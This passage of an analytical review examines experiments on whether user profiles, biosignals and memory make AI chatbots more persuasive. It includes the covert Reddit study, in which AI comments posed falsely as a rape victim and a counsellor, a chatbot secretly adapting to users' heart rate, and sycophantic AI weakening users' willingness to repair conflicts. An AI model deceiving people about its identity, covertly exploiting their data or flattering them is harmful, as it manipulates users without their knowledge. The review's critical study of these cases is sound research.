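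This is a reasonable explanation of the null result, but the evidence for it is thin. It predicts that trait-based messages will beat generic ones where demographic messages fail. Only one of Matz and Teeny's experiments can test whether trait-based messages beat generic ones, and in it, tailoring to traits helped sell a trip to Rome but did not detectably help sell shoes. Hackenburg and Margetts used political information as well as demographics, and many people regard their politics as part of who they are. A better test would compare a demographic message, a trait-based message and a generic one on the same subject in the same population.

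The claim about moral values matters most for an AI advisor. It draws on research into moral reframing, which means arguing for a position using moral values that the audience usually stresses, rather than the speaker's. Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write five speeches for action on climate change, each appealing to a different value. The loyalty speech was about standing up for the people and places one loves, and the fairness speech was about the poor communities that suffer most. When 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches, those who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but there was no such effect for care or purity.

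Dividing points shows which argument people prefer, but they could do it without changing their view of climate policy. In a later experiment, people one standard deviation more liberal were willing to give about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose speeches used liberal values than to those whose speeches used conservative ones. When another 320 people each read only one speech, matching improved their rating of it but had no detectable effect on how much they would donate. None of these experiments included a speech that appealed to no particular value.

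Tailoring can also mean choosing among finished messages instead of writing new ones. For *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested a set of American policy advertisements to learn which ones persuaded which viewers, then used machine learning to pick one for each new viewer. One alternative they compared this with was a demanding form of generic argument, the single advertisement that had performed best across all viewers. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more.

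That is a large relative gain on a small base. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by 3 points (an invented figure), a 70% improvement would bring it to about 5. The advantage showed up mainly on one of the two policies they studied, and they detected no further gain from using more than one personal characteristic. Simchon and colleagues also cite a set of 59 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found that political advertisements have small effects regardless of who sees them. Targeting can only exploit differences in how people respond, so even a perfect profile would help little if one message works about equally well on everyone.

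### When the message fits somebody else

Two experiments on charity appeals show most clearly why the comparison matters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested 658 people in one study and 642 in the other. Participants saw six social media posts, each from a different cancer charity, and could give any part of a ten-cent bonus to the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others were "falsely personalized", meaning tailored to someone as different from the reader as possible. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

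In the first study, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. The second study gave these results:

| Measure | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus given to each post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Rated persuasiveness of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness of human posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

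The matched AI posts were 0.38 points more persuasive than the mismatched ones but only as persuasive as the generic ones, so the whole difference came from the harm done by a bad fit. Without the generic posts, the difference would have looked like a benefit of tailoring. For donations in the same study, matched posts beat generic and mismatched ones by almost the same margin, so comparing only matched and mismatched posts would have given roughly the right answer. The distortion from leaving out a generic message varies by measure, and researchers can't estimate it without one.

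The gain in donations is real but tiny, about a quarter of a cent per post. Participants also saw all six posts at once and had a fixed sum to divide, so any extra money a well-matched post brought one charity was unavailable to the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tailoring makes people more generous overall.

Caffier and colleagues think personalisation worked better in the second study because its human writers addressed people like themselves, whereas the writers in the first had to imagine other groups. But both studies used the same AI posts, so this can't explain any improvement in how well the AI posts performed.

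The same problem affects the wider literature. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests in which messages matched to people's motivations did better, with an average correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of roughly 0.35. That is about twice the effect Matz, Teeny and colleagues found when they compared tailored advertisements for Rome with generic ones. They acknowledge that researchers still debate how much of the benefit of matching comes from mismatched messages doing badly.

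An advisor that infers a user's profile will sometimes get it wrong, so bad fits also matter in practice. In the invented care-home figures used earlier, a matched argument persuaded 3 more people in every 100 than a generic one, and a mismatched argument persuaded 4 fewer. If an advisor's profiles were right less than about 57% of the time, tailoring would persuade fewer people than giving everyone the generic argument. Most real errors would be milder than a completely wrong profile, so the true threshold may be lower. Still, because errors can make tailoring less persuasive, an advisor meant to persuade has a reason to tailor only when it is confident about the user.

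### From a weekend in Rome to a father's care

Holidays are a poor model for moral questions because personality affects what people enjoy. The Rome advertisement for extraverts mentioned nightlife and meeting the locals, which an extravert probably would enjoy more than an introvert, so it gave her a relevant reason to go. Matz, Teeny and colleagues suggest that matching worked better for Rome than for trainers partly because a trip offers more scope for meaningful personalisation. In the care-home case, the nearest equivalent is using the facts of the user's situation. The daughter's extraversion has no bearing on where her father ought to live, so an argument matched to it would have to work through tone and imagery alone. The gains from consumer advertising may therefore overstate what matching to personality would add to moral advice.

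Also, most of these studies measured how persuasive people found a message, not what they decided. Tailoring might only make advice seem more plausible, as adding an argument did in the bridge experiment. The charity appeals come closer to testing moral behaviour because they involved real money. But every charity funded cancer research, so the appeals mostly influenced which one people chose.

The evidence is thinnest on the kind of targeting critics fear most. Matz, Teeny and colleagues left out neuroticism because they expected messages designed for calm people to appeal to anxious people too. Simchon and colleagues studied only openness, and the 2017 campaigns used openness and extraversion. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, did study advertisements written for people high in neuroticism, but they compared AI-written ads with ads by human experts and found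 that the two did about equally well. None of these studies tested whether an appeal to guilt persuades guilt-prone people better than a generic argument does.

Two studies offer some evidence on whether telling people about tailoring makes it less effective, a point on which Susser and colleagues disagree with Benn and Lazar. In one of the ChatGPT experiments, which had 471 participants, researchers told some people that AI had written the advertisements and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither notice detectably reduced the effect of matching, but with about 160 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports a similar result for political advertisements matched to the personality trait of openness. Both studies compared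 matched messages with mismatched ones, so the advantage that remained after the warnings may partly reflect mismatched messages persuading less than untailored ones would. Matching a phone advertisement to someone's personality is also much milder than putting pressure on a known weakness, and people who are told about it may see no reason to resist.

Unlike these copywriters, an advisor in conversation can try another argument when one fails. That doesn't guarantee that tailoring will help. In a chat experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that didn't refer to the user's background.

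## Does personal information make AI more persuasive in conversation?

Personal information might be more useful in conversation than in a single message, because the AI can draw on it in every reply. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a study of short written messages, raised this possibility.

Experiments with live chatbots have so far found little evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive. In the largest, personal information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. A smaller, often-cited experiment seemed to show a large effect, but the researchers have since corrected the key figure.

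### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants first rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each participant a side at random and matched them with either GPT-4 or another participant, who argued the other side. In half of the debates, one debater also received their human opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When that debater was GPT-4, the researchers told it to "astutely use this information" to persuade. After about ten minutes of debate, participants rated the proposition again.

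According to the abstract, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time and raised the odds of agreement by 81.2%. Both figures express the same result. The 64.4% excludes ties, so the human opponent was more persuasive in the other 35.6% of cases, which gives odds of 0.644 ÷ 0.356, or about 1.81.

Neither figure shows what the personal information contributed, because GPT-4 with the information differs from a human without it in two ways at once. The full results, all relative to a human opponent without personal information, are more helpful:

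| Opponent | Change in odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Dividing the first result by the second (1.812 ÷ 1.219) gives about 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher when it had the information. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected their calculation error in *Author Correction*. The correct *p*-value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. They now say that this comparison can't establish whether personalisation gave GPT-4 any extra advantage.

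The experiment was too small to show whether personal information had no effect or a large one. Suppose 34% of people ended up agreeing with GPT-4 when it had no personal information about them (an invented figure). The best estimate is that giving it that information would raise this to about 43%, but the interval runs from 33% to 54%.

The debate format also makes the results hard to apply to advice, since the daughter wouldn't have to argue for a care home before hearing any. In an earlier version with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's position on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with their personal information moved 0.14 points towards it. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing for their assigned side before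 hearing the other one. Some of GPT-4's advantage over human opponents may therefore have come from overcoming resistance that the format created.

### A much larger test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study of about 77,000 people mentioned earlier, gives a far more precise answer. British adults rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Across three studies, the researchers used 19 models and 707 positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

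They tried three ways of personalising. In the first study, they added the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it to the model's prompt. In the second study, they gave models further training on persuasive conversations, about half of which included personal information. This information now also covered nine other items, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third method, which they used in the second and third studies, relied on a separate "reward model" trained to predict which reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and the reward model picked one, sometimes using the participant's personal information and sometimes not.

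Averaged over all methods and studies, personal information added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Models without it moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personalisation made them about 5% more persuasive. The sample was large enough to show that the effect is probably real but small.

The reward model chooses among drafts, as the imagined advisor did earlier with its twelve. According to the supplement to *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the later version of the same paper, giving the reward model personal information made its choices about 0.9 points more persuasive for open-source models. For commercial models, the gain was 0.8 points in one study and 0.4 in the next, and neither could be distinguished from chance. One reason may be that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for a profile to make much difference to the choice. The researchers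 suggest this similarity as a reason why choosing among drafts helped commercial models less in general.

Other changes mattered much more:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (estimated) | +1.59 |
| Giving the model personal information | +0.43 |
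| Telling it to appeal to the user's moral values | −0.78 |
| Telling it to draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The three rows that begin with "telling" compare each instruction with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which moved opinion by about 8.3 points.

The result for moral values is surprising, because moral reframing is close to arguing from the user's values. Models that made moral appeals may have been less persuasive because they gave fewer facts. In the third study, they offered about two checkable claims per conversation, compared with four under the basic instruction and 22 under the instruction to supply facts. But this explains only part of the shortfall. Across the instructions, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so two fewer claims would lower persuasion by roughly 0.7 points, while moral appeals lowered it by 1.8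 points in that study.

The study covered public policy issues, such as housing and public-sector pay. New facts may matter less in a personal moral decision, so an appeal to the daughter's values might work better in her case, though the study gives no direct evidence either way.

The study does show that an operator who wanted to sway users would gain more from telling the model to supply facts than from collecting users' personal data. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to supply facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up didn't detectably increase persuasion. A rule against using personal profiles would not prevent these errors.

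### Adding a plain chatbot

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that conversations lasting about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100 in the American experiments.

According to Yazan and colleagues, the chatbots in three of the experiments tailored their answers to participants' stated political preferences. A later analysis of those conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The team then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalised answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

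The first finding could easily have been misleading. If every conversation is personalised, an analyst can only check whether people changed their minds more when the chatbot personalised more. That pattern could appear even if personalisation had no effect, because talkative people give a chatbot more personal information to use and may also be more willing to reconsider. Yazan and colleagues point to a similar problem in work by Costello and colleagues, who described personalisation as persuasive although every persuasive conversation in their experiment was personalised.

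Yazan and colleagues included a plain chatbot from the start. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, but with some participants it explained them through analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and with some it added praise and emojis.

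The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only personal analogies or only a warm tone reduced this effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. The researchers suggest that personal references and praise may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The analogies also made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Once the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither the analogies alone nor the warm tone alone had a significant effect.

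This experiment tested only tailored explanations, since the reasons stayed the same. The assistant also announced the tailoring by saying "Let me explain it based on your background". An advisor that targeted the daughter's guilt probably wouldn't introduce its argument that way. The result therefore shows that clumsy personalisation can backfire, but not that subtler targeting would.

The participants' decisions hardly depended on the type of assistant. With each type, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. As in the experiments on deference, the chatbot had considerable influence even without a profile of the participant.

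### Why the results differ

GPT-4's 81% advantage was over human opponents, while the 0.43 points in the larger study come from comparing AI with AI. When Salvi and colleagues also compared AI with AI, their interval was wide enough to include anything from no effect to a large one. Their experiment therefore doesn't contradict the larger study, which is better evidence about the average effect of this kind of information on political opinions.

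The kind of personal information may still matter. Most of these experiments used demographics, stated opinions or political details, and Teeny and Matz would expect personality traits and moral values to work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their null result with written messages was not conclusive, and say they had expected other approaches to find an advantage.

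Few experiments have tested personality traits in live conversation. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a subject such as space exploration with a GPT-5 chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to behave like an extravert or an introvert, and to argue for or against the subject. Matching its personality to the participant's made little or no difference to how people rated it, though introverts found the introverted chatbot less trustworthy. Matching its opinion to the participant's made it seem more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive.

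This is only indirect evidence about targeting a user's psychology. An introvert may dislike talking to a reserved machine but still be persuaded by arguments chosen for introverts. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a trial in which a hostile assistant received users' scores on all five personality traits before steering them towards a poor choice, such as a high-fee investment fund. With 120 participants, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

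The findings about shared opinions are more relevant to sycophancy. They suggest that the daughter will probably think an advisor is more competent and trustworthy if it agrees with her.

The strength of people's existing opinions is another possible explanation. Salvi and colleagues sorted their topics by how strongly people felt about them. GPT-4 with personal information clearly outperformed human opponents on topics with weak or moderate opinions, but not on those with strong ones. This is weak evidence for Yazan and colleagues' interpretation that personalisation doesn't work on strongly held opinions. On the strong-opinion topics, the estimated advantage was still 64%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%, so it may have been as large as on the others. The sorting also corresponded only loosely to how strongly the participants themselves felt, according to the earlier version of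 Salvi and colleagues' paper.

A profile may also matter more when the AI must be brief, though none of these experiments tested this. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose what to mention. Its style was almost the same with and without personal information, and they suspect that the information changed which points it raised. The models in the larger study could make many points, and people could respond to whichever they found convincing. If this explanation is right, profiles would matter most in short answers, where users also see the fewest competing reasons.

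The models and measures differed too. GPT-4 dates from 2023, while the flood-barrier assistant used GPT-5.4, and a newer model might use a profile more effectively or benefit less from one. Results can also depend on the measure, even within one experiment. Personal analogies changed people's confidence in the flood experts by several points but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

### Every chatbot adapts to the user

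These experiments compare chatbots that have a profile of the user with chatbots that don't, but any chatbot in a live conversation responds to what the user tells it. Suppose the daughter writes, "I promised Dad he could stay, and I feel sick whenever I think about breaking my word." A chatbot without a profile could still tailor its argument to her by mentioning both the promise and the guilt in its next reply.

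In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the personal information was the participant's starting opinion and reasons. People tend to reveal these early when discussing an issue, so the chatbots without the information probably learned much of it anyway. In the later studies, the reward model also read the whole conversation before choosing a reply, even when it had no profile. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having personal information in advance, including some that never comes up in conversation, and not the value of adapting to the user.

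Comparing conversation with fixed text gives a rough upper estimate of what is missing. Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These gains are roughly seven to eight times as large as the gain from personal information.

Adaptation may account for only part of this. A nine-minute conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message and may hold people's attention better. Researchers could separate these causes by showing some participants a transcript of someone else's conversation, which would contain as many words and claims as a live one but wouldn't adapt to the reader. None of the experiments described here included such a group.

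Other results suggest that more adaptation isn't always more persuasive. Models did worse when researchers told them to begin by drawing out the user's views, although that should have given them more to adapt to. And Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what teachers say in class, GPT-4 tried four approaches:

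- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's survey answers
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued for a position
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds

All four moved opinion, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none clearly outperformed the generic message.

The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. Because the overall effects were so small, the same 41% to 52% advantage for conversation would amount to only about 1 to 2 points here. These findings are therefore compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but they don't support the idea that conversation is much more persuasive.

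In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments and worked with whatever people said. It still moved them towards a position it had instructions to promote, about as far as the other approaches did. A Socratic assistant that steers towards a verdict might also move the daughter towards it only by asking questions about her own remarks.

### What these experiments leave out

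The average results are fairly reassuring for anyone worried that profiles give AI advisors extra influence. The daughter's first message would probably contain most of what an advisor needed to tailor its argument. A stored profile would matter mainly for what she left out, such as a promise she had forgotten or a tendency to feel guilty that she had never mentioned.

But hardly any of this evidence concerns moral questions. Salvi and colleagues included one topic that comes close, whether scientists should use animals in research. They ran only five debates on each topic for each type of opponent, which is too few to show whether personal information had a different effect on that topic. None of the experiments described here had two chatbots defend the same verdict on a personal moral question, gave only one of them the user's profile, and compared what people then decided.

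These studies also don't show whether a profile helps bad arguments as much as good ones. As explained earlier, this determines whether being convinced remains a useful sign that an argument is sound. Researchers could test this even where they disagree about the right verdict, by planting a contradiction in some arguments and checking whether people are less likely to notice it when the argument is tailored to them. A small increase in overall persuasion would be more worrying if it came entirely from the flawed arguments.

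Finally, personal information could have a large effect on a few people even if its average effect is small. If it made no difference to 95 people in 100 and moved the other five by an extra 8.6 points each, the average gain would still be 0.43 points. The profiles in the largest study included party, education and trust in AI, but nothing about anxiety, grief or guilt, so that study can't show whether people with such vulnerabilities are among those strongly affected.

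## Vulnerabilities, hidden information and repeated contact

The small average effect of personal data was measured in short conversations, mostly about politics, using profiles that held little anyone would want to hide. An advisor in everyday use could have much more information about the daughter, including some she doesn't realise it has, and she might consult it every night for a month. A few recent studies come closer to these conditions.

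### What an assistant can know

Akbulut and colleagues describe how current assistants can get personal information. Users can type it into settings such as ChatGPT's "custom instructions" or Gemini's "personal context", and assistants can remember earlier conversations and draw on data from other apps. The researchers cite a 2025 news report that Gemini could use a person's search history to tailor its answers. Their own experiment used chat summaries and survey answers, and they note that email archives, browsing history and calendars might have different effects.

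Together, these sources could reveal that the daughter is prone to guilt, even though none of them records it directly. Her calendar might show that she visits her father every Sunday, her emails might contain repeated apologies to her brother, and her search history might include "is it wrong to put a parent in a home" at three in the morning. Unlike her age or political party, these records would also show when she was most distressed.

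### A chatbot that reads the pulse

Wearable devices can reveal a person's state from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what a chatbot could do with such data. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot, which argued against opinions they held on subjects such as education and social media.

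In two of the four conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. They also told it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, they removed the data and these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

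While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole session, including the conversations after disclosure, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the person started from a neutral position.

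These effects look far larger than those of stored profiles, but a sample of 24 people is too small for a precise estimate. Given the published interval, sensing could have raised the share from 26% to anywhere between about 35% and 71%. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference stands out from the noise.

It is also unclear whether the effect came from the chatbot's knowledge of the user's body. With sensing on, an average of 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and makes more assertions might seem more convincing to anyone. The researchers could have tested this explanation by giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate. If that had worked equally well, the effect would have come from the style of the replies, not from information about the user. In a preliminary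 test, judges almost always recognised emotional adaptation when the model had both the data and the instruction to use it, but the researchers didn't establish that the model read people's emotions correctly.

The persuasiveness ratings in the experiment by Eder and colleagues are weaker evidence than the changes in opinion. Chatbots that shared people's opinions were rated more persuasive, but people changed their minds more after talking to chatbots that disagreed with them.

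### Does disclosure protect people?

After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure may have caused this, but it always came at the midpoint, so every conversation after it was also a person's third or fourth. By then people may have been tired, used to the chatbot or less interested in the remaining topics. Ratings dropped abruptly after the second conversation instead of declining steadily, which fits disclosure better than fatigue but doesn't prove that disclosure was the cause. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have had to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the sensing at the start, and not the others.

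Even if disclosure did cause the drop in ratings, it may not have protected anyone. Wei and colleagues found no corresponding change in how far people's opinions moved, though with so few participants they could easily have missed a moderate one. They cite earlier studies in which disclosing that AI had produced some content changed what people thought of it more readily than whether they chose or shared it. In the experiments with matched advertisements described earlier, notices also did little to weaken the effect of matching.

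One reason may be that people can't tell from a general notice which parts of a message to discount. A participant in the headset study knew that the chatbot was using biosignals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". To take the influence into account, as Susser and colleagues think people can, the daughter would need to know that the advisor chose the picture of her father at the window because of her guilt. She wouldn't learn this from a line in the settings about "using personal data to improve responses". No study described here tested a notice specific enough to explain such a choice, so the evidence is stronger against general notices than against disclosure itself.

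### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike laboratory participants, didn't know they were in a study. It used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short abstract, describes three kinds of AI comment. For the personalised comments, one language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other models then used this profile to write a reply.

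| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the post and an inferred profile | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

AI comments did much better than human ones, but the profile added only 1.2 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so profiling could have had no effect or raised the success rate from 17% to about 26%. The generic comments also responded to personal material, because people on this forum explain what they think and why.

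The comparison with human users has two problems. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, after discarding those that were later deleted. If people who disliked the AI's comments were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The system also wrote 16 drafts for each post and used another model to choose the best, which few human commenters would do.

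Some of the AI comments' success may have come from lies about who wrote them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators later released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience, and 46% referred to the identity of the reader or of some group. The second category is broad enough to include a mention of "teenagers". The release doesn't identify which comments used a profile, so other researchers can't check whether profiling led to more of these appeals.

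The forum's rules banned AI comments, and none of the people involved had consented. The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. It said a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

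According to the moderators, a university ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication because it judged the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts. It also made formal legal demands of the university, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The ethics committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university said that such advice is not legally binding and that the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

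The experiment shows that AI can argue effectively with people who don't know they are talking to a machine. It doesn't show what happens when an AI has information about a person's weaknesses, because the team inferred only demographic and political traits. It also can't show how much the secrecy contributed to the results, because every AI comment was covert.

### Five days of advice

The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to ordinary use of an advisor. It compared a survey profile, a memory of earlier conversations and no profile. Each participant had one conversation a day, with 4,960 across all participants, on subjects such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships.

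Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it knew anything about them. After the study, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. The researchers plausibly attribute these changes to repeated exposure, but every group talked to a chatbot daily, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five times.

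Personalisation at first made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first day, the survey group was 0.41 standard deviations below the group without personalisation, and the memory group was 0.35 below it. (These figures are larger than an ordinary Cohen's *d* because the standard deviation leaves out lasting differences between people.) The researchers suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them too soon. But on the first day, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. Like the survey group's chatbot, it did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, so people may have been put off by the effect of those instructions rather than by the use of their data.

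Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. It rose fastest in the survey group, which the published estimates imply had closed about half the gap by the fifth day. A single conversation would have given a misleading picture of how people respond to a profile. Five days may also be too short, since the study can't show whether the survey group would eventually have overtaken the others.

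Memory also seems to have led people to reveal more. The researchers' count of personal disclosures rose by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 in the group without personalisation. Over the five days, the counts averaged 3.3 and 3.0, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the memory group didn't report sharing more. If this pattern is real, an advisor with a memory could build a detailed profile without its users noticing how much they had told it.

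The study found little sign that personalisation made people uncritical. In a final task, participants judged the chatbot's suggestions for new uses of a household object. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation (*d* = 0.17), but no more of the impossible ones. The survey group ended the study more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation (*d* = 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a person. They also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which giving the AI access to past chats had no detectable effect on people's emotional health but made them more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool.

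The experiment provides little evidence about exploitation, because its designers tried to prevent it. In a pilot, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions to stop this. They also told it to use the information people had given and not to speculate about their other traits. Critics of tailoring worry most about an advisor that escalates emotions and speculates about traits people haven't disclosed.

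### Advice that takes the user's side

If the daughter quarrels with her brother about their father's care and describes the argument to a chatbot, she will probably give her own side. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with her whether or not it has a stored profile of her.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In one of these experiments, detailed in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on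 a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, a reduction of 10%.

In the other experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict and imagined themselves in it. Affirmation had a larger effect there, reducing willingness to repair the conflict by 28%. The effect may have been larger because the sycophantic and frank replies differed more, or because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about invented ones.

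The earlier version doesn't describe a group that received no advice, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from frank replies making people more willing to apologise. Being less willing to apologise also isn't always a mistake. For the invented conflicts, the researchers chose cases in which online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, but in the real conflicts they heard only one side.

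In these experiments, taking account of people's personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed the effect of affirmation, and the researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible. This suggests that affirmation works on most people, at least for the traits they measured, and that the averages don't just reflect a vulnerable minority. The experiments don't settle what would happen to someone in a crisis.

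Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so its influence could build over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, including one that followed people for three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

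If the chatbot gradually replaces the daughter's brother and friends, she loses the people most likely to tell her that it is flattering her or playing on her guilt. That loss may matter more than any single piece of bad advice, because moral questions have few other checks.

Personal data could make sycophancy worse by giving a model more to agree with. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tests this by giving AI models the same questions with and without a description of the user. The questions include 250 requests for personal advice and 250 disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. Personalisation made the models more emotionally aligned with users, while its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. Each description was chosen at random,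 so it had no particular connection with the question, whereas a real profile might contain the user's side of earlier quarrels with the same person.

### Who asks a chatbot for moral verdicts

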